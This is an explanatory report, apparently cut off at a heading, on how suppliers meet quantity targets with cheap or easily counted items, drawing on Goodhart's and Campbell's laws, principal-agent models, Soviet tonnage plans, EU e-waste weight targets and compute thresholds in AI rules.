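# Meeting quantity targets with cheap or easily counted items, from factory tonnage to AI compute and data thresholds

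## What does it mean to meet a quantity target without supplying what it stands for?

Governments and companies often judge performance by an easily counted number, such as tonnes of steel, trucks through a checkpoint or computing operations. The number usually stands for something else they want, such as machines that hold together or people who have eaten, and they use it because it is easier to count than to check whether they got what they wanted. Whoever has to reach the number can sometimes do so with the cheapest items that qualify, without supplying what was wanted, and still report every figure correctly.

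In an invented example, a bolt factory gets 100 tonnes of steel a year and can press heavy bolts of 50 grams, for bridges and tractors, or light bolts of 2 grams, for radios and hinges. The steel is enough for 2 million heavy bolts or 50 million light ones. Customers need 1 million heavy bolts and 25 million light ones, which together weigh 100 tonnes. Each bolt takes one stroke of the press, and both strokes and steel cost money.

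Suppose the ministry sets a plan of 100 tonnes. Any mixture of bolts that uses up the steel weighs 100 tonnes, so the director chooses the one that takes the least work. The customers' mixture takes 26 million strokes of the press and heavy bolts alone take 2 million, so he makes heavy bolts. The ministry then changes the plan to 26 million pieces, the number the customers need. He can't meet this plan with heavy bolts, because the steel would run out at 2 million. The customers' mixture would meet it, but 26 million light bolts would too, with the same number of strokes and only 52 tonnes of steel, so he makes light bolts. If the ministry also paid a bonus for every extra piece, he would press the remaining steel too and report 50 million.

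| | Heavy bolts | Light bolts | Weight | Pieces | What customers lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture customers need | 1 million | 25 million | 100 t | 26 million | nothing |
| Output under a plan of 100 tonnes | 2 million | none | 100 t | 2 million | 25 million light bolts |
| Output under a plan of 26 million pieces | none | 26 million | 52 t | 26 million | 1 million heavy bolts |

Both annual reports are true. An inspector would find 100 tonnes of output from the first year and 26 million bolts from the second. Soviet planners had much the same problem with real factories.

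The *counted quantity* is the number an authority uses to judge compliance, which was tonnes in the first year and pieces in the second. The *function* is what the authority wants that number to stand for, here machines and bridges that hold together. *Substitution* means meeting the rule with items that count but supply little or none of the function. Substitution can be partial. Even in the heavy-bolt year, the customers got the million heavy bolts they needed, plus a million they had no use for. A tonne of the customers' mixture contains 260,000 useful bolts, while a tonne of that year's output contained 10,000 useful bolts.

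### What substitution is not

A director who produces 70 tonnes and records 100 is engaged in *false reporting* (stating a quantity that nobody produced or delivered), which differs from substitution and calls for a different remedy. An auditor with an accurate scale will catch the false report, but weighing the output of a factory that met its target with heavy bolts would reveal nothing wrong.

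An authority's measure can also fail without anyone exploiting it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for, so storm damage predicted from their readings will be wrong in the worst storms. The paper sorts measurement failures into four kinds, three of which can happen without anyone gaming the measure. In the "regressional" kind, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. In the "extremal" kind, a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down outside it, as in the wind example. In the "causal" kind, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind that was measured beforehand.

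Substitution belongs to their remaining kind, the "adversarial" one, in which another party with its own goals causes the failure. It fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The snakes in the story were real and the count was accurate. In general, the regulator attaches a reward to a measure, and the other party then changes something else that affects the measure, which the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. In the bolt factory, this was the average weight of a bolt. Tonnage equals the number of bolts multiplied by their average weight. While the factory made the customers' mixture, that average stayed near 3.8 grams, so more tonnes did mean more bolts, but the director then raised the average to 50 grams.

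A producer may also use less material because it has become more efficient. If the factory's engineers find a stronger steel that lets a 40-gram heavy bolt bear the load that used to require 50 grams, the same 26 million bolts will weigh 90 tonnes. Customers lose nothing, but a ministry that counts tonnes will record a shortfall of 10. Using less material per bolt therefore doesn't prove substitution, which depends on whether the bolts still serve their function. That can be hard for an outsider to check, since an authority that could easily observe the function would have had little reason to rely on a count.

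### Minimum targets, limits and triggers

So far the ministry has set *minimum targets*, rules that require at least a given counted quantity. Manheim and Garrabrant write such a rule as M ≥ c, where M is the measure and c is the threshold the regulator chooses. A *limit* reverses the inequality, M ≤ c, and allows at most a given quantity. A *trigger* is a quantity above which extra duties apply.

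Minimum targets and limits can create opposite incentives for how much function a party puts into each counted unit. Total function equals the number of counted units multiplied by the function in each. Under a minimum target, the party must supply the units, but adding function to them usually costs extra and doesn't count toward the target, so it has a reason to put in less. A limit makes the units scarce, so a party that wants the function for its own purposes has a reason to put more into each one.

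If a country protects its bolt makers by capping imports at 1 million bolts a year, an importer who earns more on a heavy bolt than on a light one will fill the allowance with heavy bolts. If the cap is in tonnes, he will import the bolts that earn the most per tonne. Either way he obeys the rule, but domestic makers face more competition than the officials who set the cap intended.

Limits also make it harder to tell efficiency from evasion. Under an import cap in tonnes, the stronger steel lets the importer bring in 25 per cent more heavy bolts of the same strength. The engineers who developed it were improving a bolt and may never have heard of the cap, but their work still weakens it. Whether anyone meant to get round the rule therefore often matters less with a limit than with a minimum target.

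A trigger gives the same incentive to stay below it as a limit does, but a party may cross a trigger and accept the consequences. If the law requires a yearly safety inspection of every factory that presses more than 100 tonnes, an owner can stop at 99. Whether he does depends on what the inspection costs him and what the extra tonnes would earn.

Triggers are the form that matters most for AI rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as a common way to decide which organisations a policy covers, and gives computation and numbers of users as examples of what to count. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that policymakers be able to change what is counted as well as the figure. The European Union's AI Act has such a trigger, at 10^25 computing operations.

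### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who write about gamed measures nearly always cite one of two "laws" from the 1970s. Both are broader than substitution.

Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found what looked like a stable relationship between the amount of money the public held, its income and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years, at least for broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. He puts much of the blame on banks competing for market share. They offered such high interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back. These deposits properly counted as broad money,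 but they were little evidence that anyone was about to spend it.

The same thing was happening abroad, and Goodhart noticed that whichever definition of money a central bank chose as its preferred indicator almost always failed worst. He wrote this up as what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first to refer to the law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the standard wording, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

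Goodhart's law is about regularities and does not require anyone to cheat. Steele (1999) points out in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity may be genuine while it lasts, but it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and an attempt at control can change them. The banks of 1972 had no money target to fulfil, so their behaviour does not count as substitution, although it also changed the meaning of a number that was still correct.

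The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) sets out what he called "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more reason they have to tamper with it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. Both the indicator and the work it measures may therefore be corrupted.

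Campbell's examples include both false figures and accurate ones that met the target without serving its purpose. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved, and the rates became false. Officers left complaints unrecorded, and burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. In an employment office whose managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the placements were real, but staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", and it is better at showing that such things happen than how often.

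One of Campbell's cases shows how the parties can disagree about what function a target was meant to serve. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions that would appear in the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that test, and that they had delivered them. Campbell reports that most people considered the episode a scandal. It was substitution as this report uses the term, because the school authorities were presumably paying for educated children. But the contractors had a point about the wording of the deal, and anyone accused of substitution can make the same argument.

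Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both cover cases where the number becomes inaccurate and cases where it stays accurate. Substitution is narrower, covering only cases where the number stays accurate but its meaning changes. A model by Hennessy and Goodhart helps show the difference. In it, a statistician predicts an outcome *y* from a measured quantity *x*, using the relationship *y* = β*x* plus random error, where β is the amount of outcome that goes with one unit of *x*. People who want a favourable prediction then manipulate the measurement, so that the statistician sees *x* + *a* instead of *x*. In the simplest version, the best amount of manipulation for them is *a* = β/*c*, where *c* reflects how quickly the cost of manipulation rises. People therefore distort a measure more when the prediction depends heavily on it and when distorting it costs them little.

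In that model, the problem is *a*, the gap between the reported figure and the true one. With substitution, *a* is zero because the factory really did press 100 tonnes, but β fell from 260,000 useful bolts per tonne to 10,000. Better scales would reduce *a* but would not affect β. To notice the fall in β, somebody has to look at the bolts or ask the customers.

### What people count in AI

Rules for AI can also use countable quantities, as factory targets used tonnes and pieces. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers need large amounts of data and computation to produce the general-purpose models behind today's AI systems. A regulator can ask for the total amount of each.

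A computer trains a model by doing arithmetic. One *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The totals are so long that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so 10^25 is ten times 10^24. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and describes how fast a chip works.)

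*Training compute* is the total number of operations a developer uses to create a model. *Inference compute* is the number of operations the finished model uses each time somebody runs it, for instance to answer a question. Developers count text data in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; "unscrewing" might be three tokens.

Counts of tokens and computing operations, like tonnes, don't measure quality. A token from a surgery textbook adds as much to the total as a token from a page of spam, and a multiplication that improves the model counts the same as one that repeats earlier work.

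## Why does a quantity target draw effort away from what is not counted?

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, summed up the problem in the title of a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Managers hope for B but pay for A, and their staff give them A. A count of tonnes or tokens can be an A in this sense. The reasoning behind Kerr's title needs four premises:

1. What the authority wants has several attributes, such as the number of bolts, their sizes and their strength.
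2. Some of these attributes cost much less to measure than others.
3. The supplier's reward depends on the measured attributes. The reward may be a price, a bonus or the avoidance of a penalty.
4. The supplier decides how much of each attribute to provide, and providing more of any of them costs him something.

A supplier who cares only about his reward and his costs will then provide an unmeasured attribute only to the extent that it comes with a measured one. This conclusion can fail if any of the premises is false. For example, a factory that can make only one size of bolt cannot choose a mix of sizes, so its tonnage is a reliable guide to the number of bolts.

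### What it costs to measure the thing itself

Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982) illustrates the problem with a shopper who wants orange juice. A shop can weigh an orange cheaply and accurately, but the weight includes the skin, and nobody can see how much juice is inside. The grower knows more about his oranges than the shopper does and may profit by selling ones with less juice than the shopper expects.

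In Barzel's example, shoppers want tasty apples but can't judge the taste in the shop. They know that redder apples tend to taste better, so they pay more for them. Growers will therefore buy a fertiliser that only makes apples redder, even if nobody values the colour for itself, but not one that only improves the taste. Nobody has reported anything false, because the apples really are red. A grower need not know that he is exploiting the measure, since he sees only that red apples fetch a higher price.

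Barzel thinks that each further dose of fertiliser probably reddens an apple less than the one before, so growers stop when the next dose would cost more than it earned. If every dose brought the same return, they would continue until colour meant nothing and shoppers stopped paying for redness. Growers would then give up the fertiliser, colour would become a good guide again and the cycle would restart. With diminishing returns, redder apples still taste better on average, but colour is a worse guide than it used to be. Shoppers go on using it because the alternatives would leave them worse off, so a measure can stay in use for a long time while suppliers exploit it.

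Barzel presumes that the measures people use correlate highly with what they want and also resist this kind of degradation. An authority that chooses a count by looking at past data checks only the correlation. To check whether the count resists degradation, it would have to ask how cheaply a supplier could raise the count without changing anything else.

### When two tasks compete for the same effort

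Economists study such problems as dealings between a principal and an agent. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes the classic model, in which the agent's action produces output that the principal owns. When the agent has only one task, the usual argument against a strong reward is risk. Luck affects the measured result, and because most people dislike an income that depends on luck, the principal has to pay them more to accept it.

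Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, were puzzled that many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. They argue that most jobs include several tasks, and a reward for one of them changes how people divide their attention. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. If it inspects the pieces carefully, it may get good pieces, but workers may neglect to maintain the machines.

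They apply this to a dispute over whether American schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Suppose the test measures basic skills, such as arithmetic, but not "higher-order thinking". Let B₁ be the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ the value of one more unit on higher-order thinking. The best reward depends on how the teacher's effort on higher-order thinking changes when the teacher puts more effort into basic skills.

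The teacher gets no reward for thinking skills, so he works on them only up to the point where any more would be a burden to him. If he adds a unit of work on basic skills, he is more tired, and further work on thinking skills becomes harder by an amount that Holmstrom and Milgrom write as C₁₂. Cutting back on thinking skills makes that work easier again, by C₂₂ for each unit he drops. He therefore drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The school gains B₁ from the added unit but loses B₂ on each unit dropped, so if the test is perfectly accurate, the best reward for a unit of basic skills is:

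reward = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Suppose a unit of work on basic skills is worth $10 to the school and a unit on thinking skills is worth $20. If each added unit of basic skills displaces a quarter of a unit of thinking skills, the school should pay $5 for it rather than $10. If it displaces half a unit, the school should pay nothing, even though the work is valuable and the test measures it exactly. If it displaces three quarters of a unit, the formula gives minus $5, which is a bonus for low scores. A teacher who could lower the scores without effort would collect that bonus, so the best reward is again zero.

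The opposite can happen when the tasks help each other. If teaching arithmetic makes it easier to teach reasoning, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more than $10. A stronger reward for the counted task then increases effort on the uncounted one as well. So a target draws effort away from what is not counted only where the tasks compete for the same time, money or material, as heavy and light bolts compete for steel.

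Holmstrom and Milgrom also give an extreme case, in which a contractor remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to her. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides his attention. He'll divide it however she asks if she pays only the fee, but even a small bonus for punctuality will make him put all his attention into finishing on time. She therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if he doesn't mind risk. The result is this extreme because he is assumed to have no preference of his own about how to divide his attention, and a contractor who liked careful work would respond more gradually.

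The paper's evidence is about which contracts firms choose. Fast-food companies typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees, who own the restaurant and would suffer if it ran down, kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent agents was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. Both findings fit the theory, but neither is evidence that anyone neglected an uncounted task. Home remodelling contracts lack bonuses for punctuality, but the paper notes that this may also be because customers often change the design halfway through. The paper's one concrete case of distortion by testing is a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils test answers, which is closer to falsifying the count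 than to shifting effort.

### How much a distorted measure can achieve

An authority can get a poor result even if the tasks don't compete. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk comes from the luck in the measure, while distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise the value. Leaving out risk shows what distortion does alone.

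Suppose a city pays a crew to repair roads by preparing the ground and then laying asphalt. The city wants roads that last. A unit of effort on preparation adds 3 to the value of the roads, and a unit on laying asphalt adds 1. But the city counts square metres of new surface. A unit of effort on laying asphalt adds 3 to that count. Preparation still adds 1 because the machines run a little faster on firm ground.

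Write the crew's effort as *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂), with laying first. The values form another pair, *f* = (1, 3), and so do the contributions to the count, *g* = (3, 1). The product *f*·*a* means multiplying the pairs item by item and adding up:

- value = *f*·*a* = *a*₁ + 3*a*₂
- count = *g*·*a* = 3*a*₁ + *a*₂
- cost to the crew = |*a*|²/2 = (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2

Under the cost formula, each further unit of a task is harder than the last. If the city pays *b* for each square metre, another unit of laying earns the crew 3*b* and costs it *a*₁, so the crew stops laying when *a*₁ = 3*b*. By the same reasoning, *a*₂ = *b*, so *a* = *bg*. The crew therefore divides its effort 3 to 1, the same ratio as in the count, and *f* has no influence on the mix.

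The city can choose only *b*. It wants the largest surplus, which is the value of the roads minus the cost of the work. (The payment drops out, because it only moves money from the city to the crew.) Putting *a* = *bg* into the formulas gives:

surplus = *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2 = 6*b* − 5*b*²

The surplus is largest, at 1.8, when *b*\* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|² = 6/10 = 0.6. If the city could direct the work itself, it would ask for *a* = *f*, that is, 1 unit of laying and 3 of preparation, and the surplus would be |*f*|²/2 = 5. The best possible reward therefore produces 36 per cent of the surplus that directing the work would.

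| | Laying | Preparation | Count | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work the city wants | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward *b* = 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Reward *b* = 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Reward *b* = 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Reward *b* = 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 9 | 11.25 | −2.25 |

The city's share of the surplus is, in general, (*f*·*g*)²/(|*f*|²|*g*|²), the square of the cosine of the angle between *f* and *g* drawn as arrows. Here the angle is about 53 degrees, its cosine is 0.6 and the square is 0.36. The city would get the whole surplus if the arrows pointed the same way and none of it if they were at right angles, in which case the best reward would be zero. The length of *g* doesn't affect the share, so the city would have to count something else to increase it, and counting in square feet or surveying more precisely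 would not help.

A stronger reward shrinks the net gain. As *b* rises from 0.6 to 1.2, the count doubles and the roads improve, but the crew's costs rise faster than the value. At 1.2 no net gain is left, and above that the city would be better off with no reward and no roadworks. The count still rises in every row of the table, so an official who looked only at the count would see steady progress.

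Many authorities set a minimum target instead of paying by the unit. The work the city wants has a count of 6, so the city might require 6 and fine any crew that falls short. The cheapest way to reach 6 is 1.8 units of laying and 0.6 of preparation, the same work as under the best reward. The crew reports the same count as a crew that did the job properly, but its work costs 1.8 instead of 5 and the value falls from 10 to 3.6. If the city notices the bad roads and raises the target until the value is back at 10, it must require a count of nearly 17. The work then costs almost 14, more than the roads are worth.

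Only one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure, the adversarial one, fits this example. The failure isn't regressional, because luck doesn't affect the count. It isn't extremal, because the value has already collapsed at a count of 6, which good work also produces. The city's own reward set off the failure, but only through a crew that was free to change the mix, so the failure is adversarial rather than causal.

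In this version of the model, a higher reward increases both kinds of work, including preparation, but always in a ratio of three to one, although the city wants one to three. If both also drew on the same limited hours, as the tasks do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a higher reward could reduce preparation.

### Do professional norms hold suppliers back?

Many teachers, engineers and road crews take pride in their work and would do it reasonably well whatever the authority counted, but the explanation so far has been about suppliers who care little about the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom partly allow for such pride by assuming that people enjoy work up to a certain amount, and that teachers teach some thinking skills without any reward.

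Norms can make a large difference. Suppose the road crew cares about the value of the roads half as much as the city does. Without any bonus, it will do half of the work the city wants, 0.5 units of laying and 1.5 of preparation, for a surplus of 3.75 out of 5. That is twice the surplus from an indifferent crew with the best bonus. A bonus of 0.3 raises the surplus to 4.2, or 84 per cent. But a bonus of 0.6, the best rate for an indifferent crew, brings it back to 3.75, and a bonus of 1.2 leaves only 0.15, because the reward now outweighs the crew's concern for the roads, even though that concern hasn't changed.

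In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr's "folly" that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. Chaigneau (2026) gives a reason why this might work. In his model, firms do best to hire managers who are biased toward whatever is hard to measure. The firms can then offer strong rewards for what is easy to measure, because the managers' own preferences keep them from neglecting the rest. This could explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments tie little of their chief executives' pay to those aims, and instead pursue them by hiring chief executives who care about them.

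A regulator rarely has that choice, because its rule covers every factory or company in an industry, including the ones whose managers care least. Competition can also make it unprofitable to be conscientious. In Barzel's example, a grower who uses less of the reddening fertiliser loses more in revenue than he saves in costs, because he can't convince shoppers that his paler apples taste as good. Norms are therefore a better defence inside an organisation that selects its staff and keeps its rewards modest than in an industry where firms compete on what is counted.

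### Do repeat buyers punish poor quality?

A shopper who gets dry oranges can buy from someone else next week, and Barzel gives this option a large role. Using a product is often the cheapest way to measure it, and a brand name gives the seller something to lose, since one bad tin of peas damages the reputation of all the others. A buyer who expects to buy the brand more often can punish it more severely, so he needs to inspect less. A canner may therefore spend a good deal to keep its peas the same from year to year, although no regulator requires it.

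But this protection depends on who buys and on what terms. Barzel compares ordinary sales with futures markets, where traders agree now on a later delivery. The exchange certifies that the goods meet a written specification and that the money arrives, so neither party needs to know or trust the other. Traders tend to call farm products sold this way "garbage" grade, even though they meet the full specification. According to Barzel, this is because sellers aren't paid for attributes the specification leaves out. If a seller could slow the spoilage of his crop, for example, he would do it for regular customers but not for an anonymous buyer who pays by the specification. Producers sell their better goods to regular customers and use the futures market to sell whatever those customers won't take.

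If this is right, goods with the same specification should sell for more in the ordinary market than in the futures market, and futures contracts should have longer specifications to make up for the missing trust. Barzel predicts both but has not tested them. He calls his evidence "only illustrative", and the explanation for the garbage grade is a plausible but unconfirmed reading of a trade term.

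A quantity rule puts suppliers in much the same position as the futures market does. The authority accepts whatever meets the written terms, and it usually doesn't drive on the road or fit the bolt itself. The people who do may notice poor quality quickly, but the supplier loses nothing unless they can buy elsewhere or the authority listens to them. They may also notice too late. A badly prepared road can look perfect on the day the city measures it and break up a few winters later, after the city has paid the crew.

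## What happened when production and recycling targets were set in tons?

The Soviet Union ran its industry on output targets for about sixty years. Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, set targets for the industrial ministries, which divided them among their factories. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998) uses the archives of Gosplan and the Soviet statistical office to study the system between 1928 and 1950. Planners could set targets for coal, steel or electricity in tonnes and kilowatt-hours, but industry soon made tens of thousands of products, too many for anyone in Moscow to follow. So planners added unlike products together and gave each factory a single target in tonnes, pieces or roubles. Customers' detailed orders then had to add up to that total, whether or not it matched what the customers needed.

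A director earned a bonus for fulfilling the plan and risked a police investigation if he failed. Failure would not close his factory, because the state guaranteed it a market and an income. Customers who disliked the goods usually couldn't buy elsewhere, so they lacked the power that Barzel attributes to repeat buyers.

Planners also tended to base the next target on the last result, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory with a plan of 100 tonnes could make 120. If its director delivers all 120, he may get a larger bonus now, but he'll probably face a plan of 120 next year and could lose that year's bonus if a single machine breaks, so he does better to deliver 102. Harrison describes producers who complained about their targets, hid spare capacity and deliberately underperformed to keep the planners' expectations low. Evsei Liberman, an economist who wanted factories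 to have more freedom, conceded in the *Liberman Proposal* of 1962 that the factories' own plan calculations were usually "far lower than their true potentials".

A producer could also try to make this year's performance look better than it was. Harrison distinguishes lying, which meant falsifying the returns, from "fulfilling the plan to the letter", which meant putting effort only into what the quota measured. The second method, substitution, was safer because the returns were true. The authorities punished even small lies harshly, and a factory that claimed goods it hadn't delivered needed its customers to keep quiet.

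### How well documented are the Soviet cases?

Premier Nikolai Bulganin gave figures for several products in a July 1955 speech, which Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) quote in *The Product Mix*. In 1954 the ministry in charge of iron and steel beat its plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tonnes. But it fell short by 155,000 tonnes on special rolled sections, which were already scarce, 85,000 on rolled wire and 25,000 on rolled wheels, a total of 265,000 tonnes. If all three counted toward the plan for rolled metal, the ministry must have made at least 438,000 tonnes more than planned of other kinds. Bulganin didn't explain the shortfall, and the ministry may have lacked the right rolling mills. But he called the neglect of targets for particular products a "mistaken practice" and gave similar examples from three other ministries.

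The British economist Alec Nove collected many of the best-known examples. In *An Economic History of the USSR* (1969), he wrote that mills made steel sheet too heavy because their plans were in tons, and accepting orders for thin sheet put those plans at risk. A tonne of steel makes about 64 square metres of sheet 2 millimetres thick, or about 127 square metres at half the thickness, so a mill making the thinner sheet had to roll twice the area for the same credit. Nove later wrote that sheet glass was too heavy and paper too thick for the same reason. He also cited a complaint by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, printed in *Pravda* on 2 July 1959, about heavy chandeliers, whose makers also had plans in tons.

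Nove called these examples "semi-anecdotal". He doesn't say in his list how overweight the sheet was or how many mills made it that way. The list is good evidence that the practice existed and that the country's leaders knew about it, but weak evidence of how much steel the practice wasted.

A target in tons apparently kept a better kind of pipe off the market. According to Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning*, the Soviet chemical industry wanted to replace cast-iron pipes, which corroded, with plastic ones, but could not persuade any factory to make them. Pipe quotas were in tons, so a factory that switched to the lighter material would immediately have fallen behind. The magazine says only that this "reportedly" happened. If it did, factories refused an improvement that would have lowered their tonnage, as stronger steel would have done in the bolt factory, but they did not have to make their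 existing pipes any worse.

The most famous case, a Soviet nail factory, is also the most weakly supported, and is safer to use as an illustration than as evidence. In the usual version, the factory made only tiny nails when its target was set in pieces, and only huge ones after planners changed the target to weight. The story probably owes much of its fame to a cartoon that by most accounts appeared in 1954 in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. It shows a single giant nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager replies that this doesn't matter, since they have fulfilled the plan in one go. *Newsweek* presented both stages of the story as fact in 1957 and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. A real factory may have inspired the cartoonist.

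Even the better cases need careful interpretation, because Soviet goods could be bad for reasons unrelated to the unit used in the plan. Nutter and colleagues quote Nove's warning that an industry staffed by "half-trained ex-peasants" would spoil a lot of work under any system. Nove also pointed out that the authorities used the press selectively, so a burst of complaints might only mean that they were starting a campaign or wanted to discredit a minister. Nutter and colleagues accept most of this but consider the warning too strong, because Soviet industry had generally favoured quantity over quality.

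Some of the reported failures did not involve substitution. In the 1920s a Soviet commission found boxes of matches with 15 per cent too few matches. A count of boxes would have overstated the number of matches delivered, but the remedy was to count the matches. A textile rule from the 1930s is closer to substitution. It classed a bolt of woollen cloth as defective only if it had more than 120 holes and 240 spots, so a mill could truthfully report cloth as standard even if nobody would want to wear it.

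The same economy also made some very good products. Nutter and colleagues retell the story of a Western artillery officer who admired the guns of a Soviet anti-aircraft battery during the Second World War, then broke a dozen Soviet matches trying to light his pipe. The state gave weapons and heavy industry priority, and the armed forces had their own inspectors in the factories. The biggest improvements in quality were in metals, machinery and munitions, so tonnage targets did not prevent all progress even in the industries that used them most. In Baker's model, the arrows for count and value pointed in different directions but were not at right angles, because more steel of almost any kind meets much of the need in a country that has very little.

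### Changing the unit

When planners counted something other than weight, factories usually neglected a different attribute. The 1955 speech gives an example that mirrors the one about rolled metal. The machine tool ministry beat its 1954 plan for the total quantity of lathes and of forging and pressing machines, apparently counted by the piece, but missed its plan for the more important heavy types. As in the bolt factory, heavy machines would have cost more to make and earned no extra credit.

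Setting targets in roubles instead of tons let planners count lathes and light bulbs in one total and give more credit for a lathe, but it also rewarded factories for using expensive materials. Khrushchev also complained in 1959 about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way for furniture makers to fulfil a plan in roubles.

If planners had valued output at current prices, a factory could have met its target by charging more. From the first Five-Year Plan they therefore used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". This worked for goods sold that year. For a product that appeared later, somebody had to invent a 1926/27 price, and producers tried to get it set as high as possible.

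Suppose a factory replaces a lamp that has an unchanged price of 10 roubles with a slightly different model that costs about the same to make. If the planners accept an unchanged price of 15 roubles for the new lamp, recorded output rises by 50 per cent even though the factory makes no more lamps than before. Harrison found that the planners limited this practice but never fully stopped it. They abolished the system in 1950 and soon restored it with a new base year. Official statistics also used unchanged prices, and by that measure Soviet industrial output grew more than elevenfold between 1928 and 1950. Most Western observers suspected that this figure was exaggerated.

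Transport plans used ton-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels. A lorry that carries 10 tonnes over 100 kilometres counts as 1,000 ton-kilometres. A detour of another 100 kilometres adds 1,000 more, but it also doubles the fuel used and keeps the lorry from other work, while the customer receives the same load. Nove reports that vehicles made useless journeys to fulfil such plans.

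In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky, who worked at a Gosplan research institute for almost 14 years before he emigrated, describes a later attempt to fix the rouble target. Until 1965 the main indicator was gross value of output, which included unfinished goods, so a factory could meet its plan by starting many products and finishing few. A reform that year replaced this indicator with sales revenue, which included only goods that a customer had accepted. That gave customers some influence, though probably not much, because a customer who has waited months for steel will often take the wrong steel. Kushnirsky thinks the reform as a whole clearly failed.

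China's leaders had a similar problem with tonnage in 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, when they mobilised millions of peasants to make steel in small backyard furnaces. Much of the metal was too poor to use. Local officials also exaggerated their results in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from substituting poor metal for usable steel and how much came from false reporting.

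### Electronic waste in the European Union

The European Union still sets targets by weight for waste electrical and electronic equipment (WEEE), which includes fridges, phones, lamps and solar panels. The rules are meant to keep hazardous substances out of the environment and to recover useful materials. Each year, every member state must collect either 65 per cent of the average annual weight of equipment sold over the previous three years, or 85 per cent of the weight of electronic waste generated that year.

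Market Business News' *EU e-waste collection remains far below its main target* reports 2024 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Member states collected 12.3 kilograms of e-waste per person, or 39 per cent of average sales from 2021 to 2023. This implies average sales of about 31.5 kilograms per person, so meeting the 65 per cent target would have required collecting about 20.5 kilograms. Only Bulgaria, Slovakia, Czechia and Latvia met the 65 per cent target. Nine countries used the alternative target, and Poland and Austria met it.

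Part of this shortfall comes from the formula. If a household buys solar panels in 2022, their weight raises the collection target for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the panels may stay on the roof for decades. According to the WEEE Forum's *Towards more meaningful and robust WEEE management targets* (2025), the weight of solar equipment sold in the EU grew by 23 per cent a year between 2013 and 2022. In Ireland the collection rate fell from 43.6 to 41.5 per cent between 2023 and 2024, although collection from both households and businesses increased. The rate would have become misleading even if nobody had gamed it, because the amount people throw away no longer has a fairly steady relation to the amount they have recently bought.

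The WEEE Forum calls the target unachievable and wants the Commission to stop using it to detect breaches of the law. The Forum represents organisations that collect waste on behalf of manufacturers, so it has an interest in an easier target, but its argument about long-lived products is sound.

### Do collectors neglect small devices?

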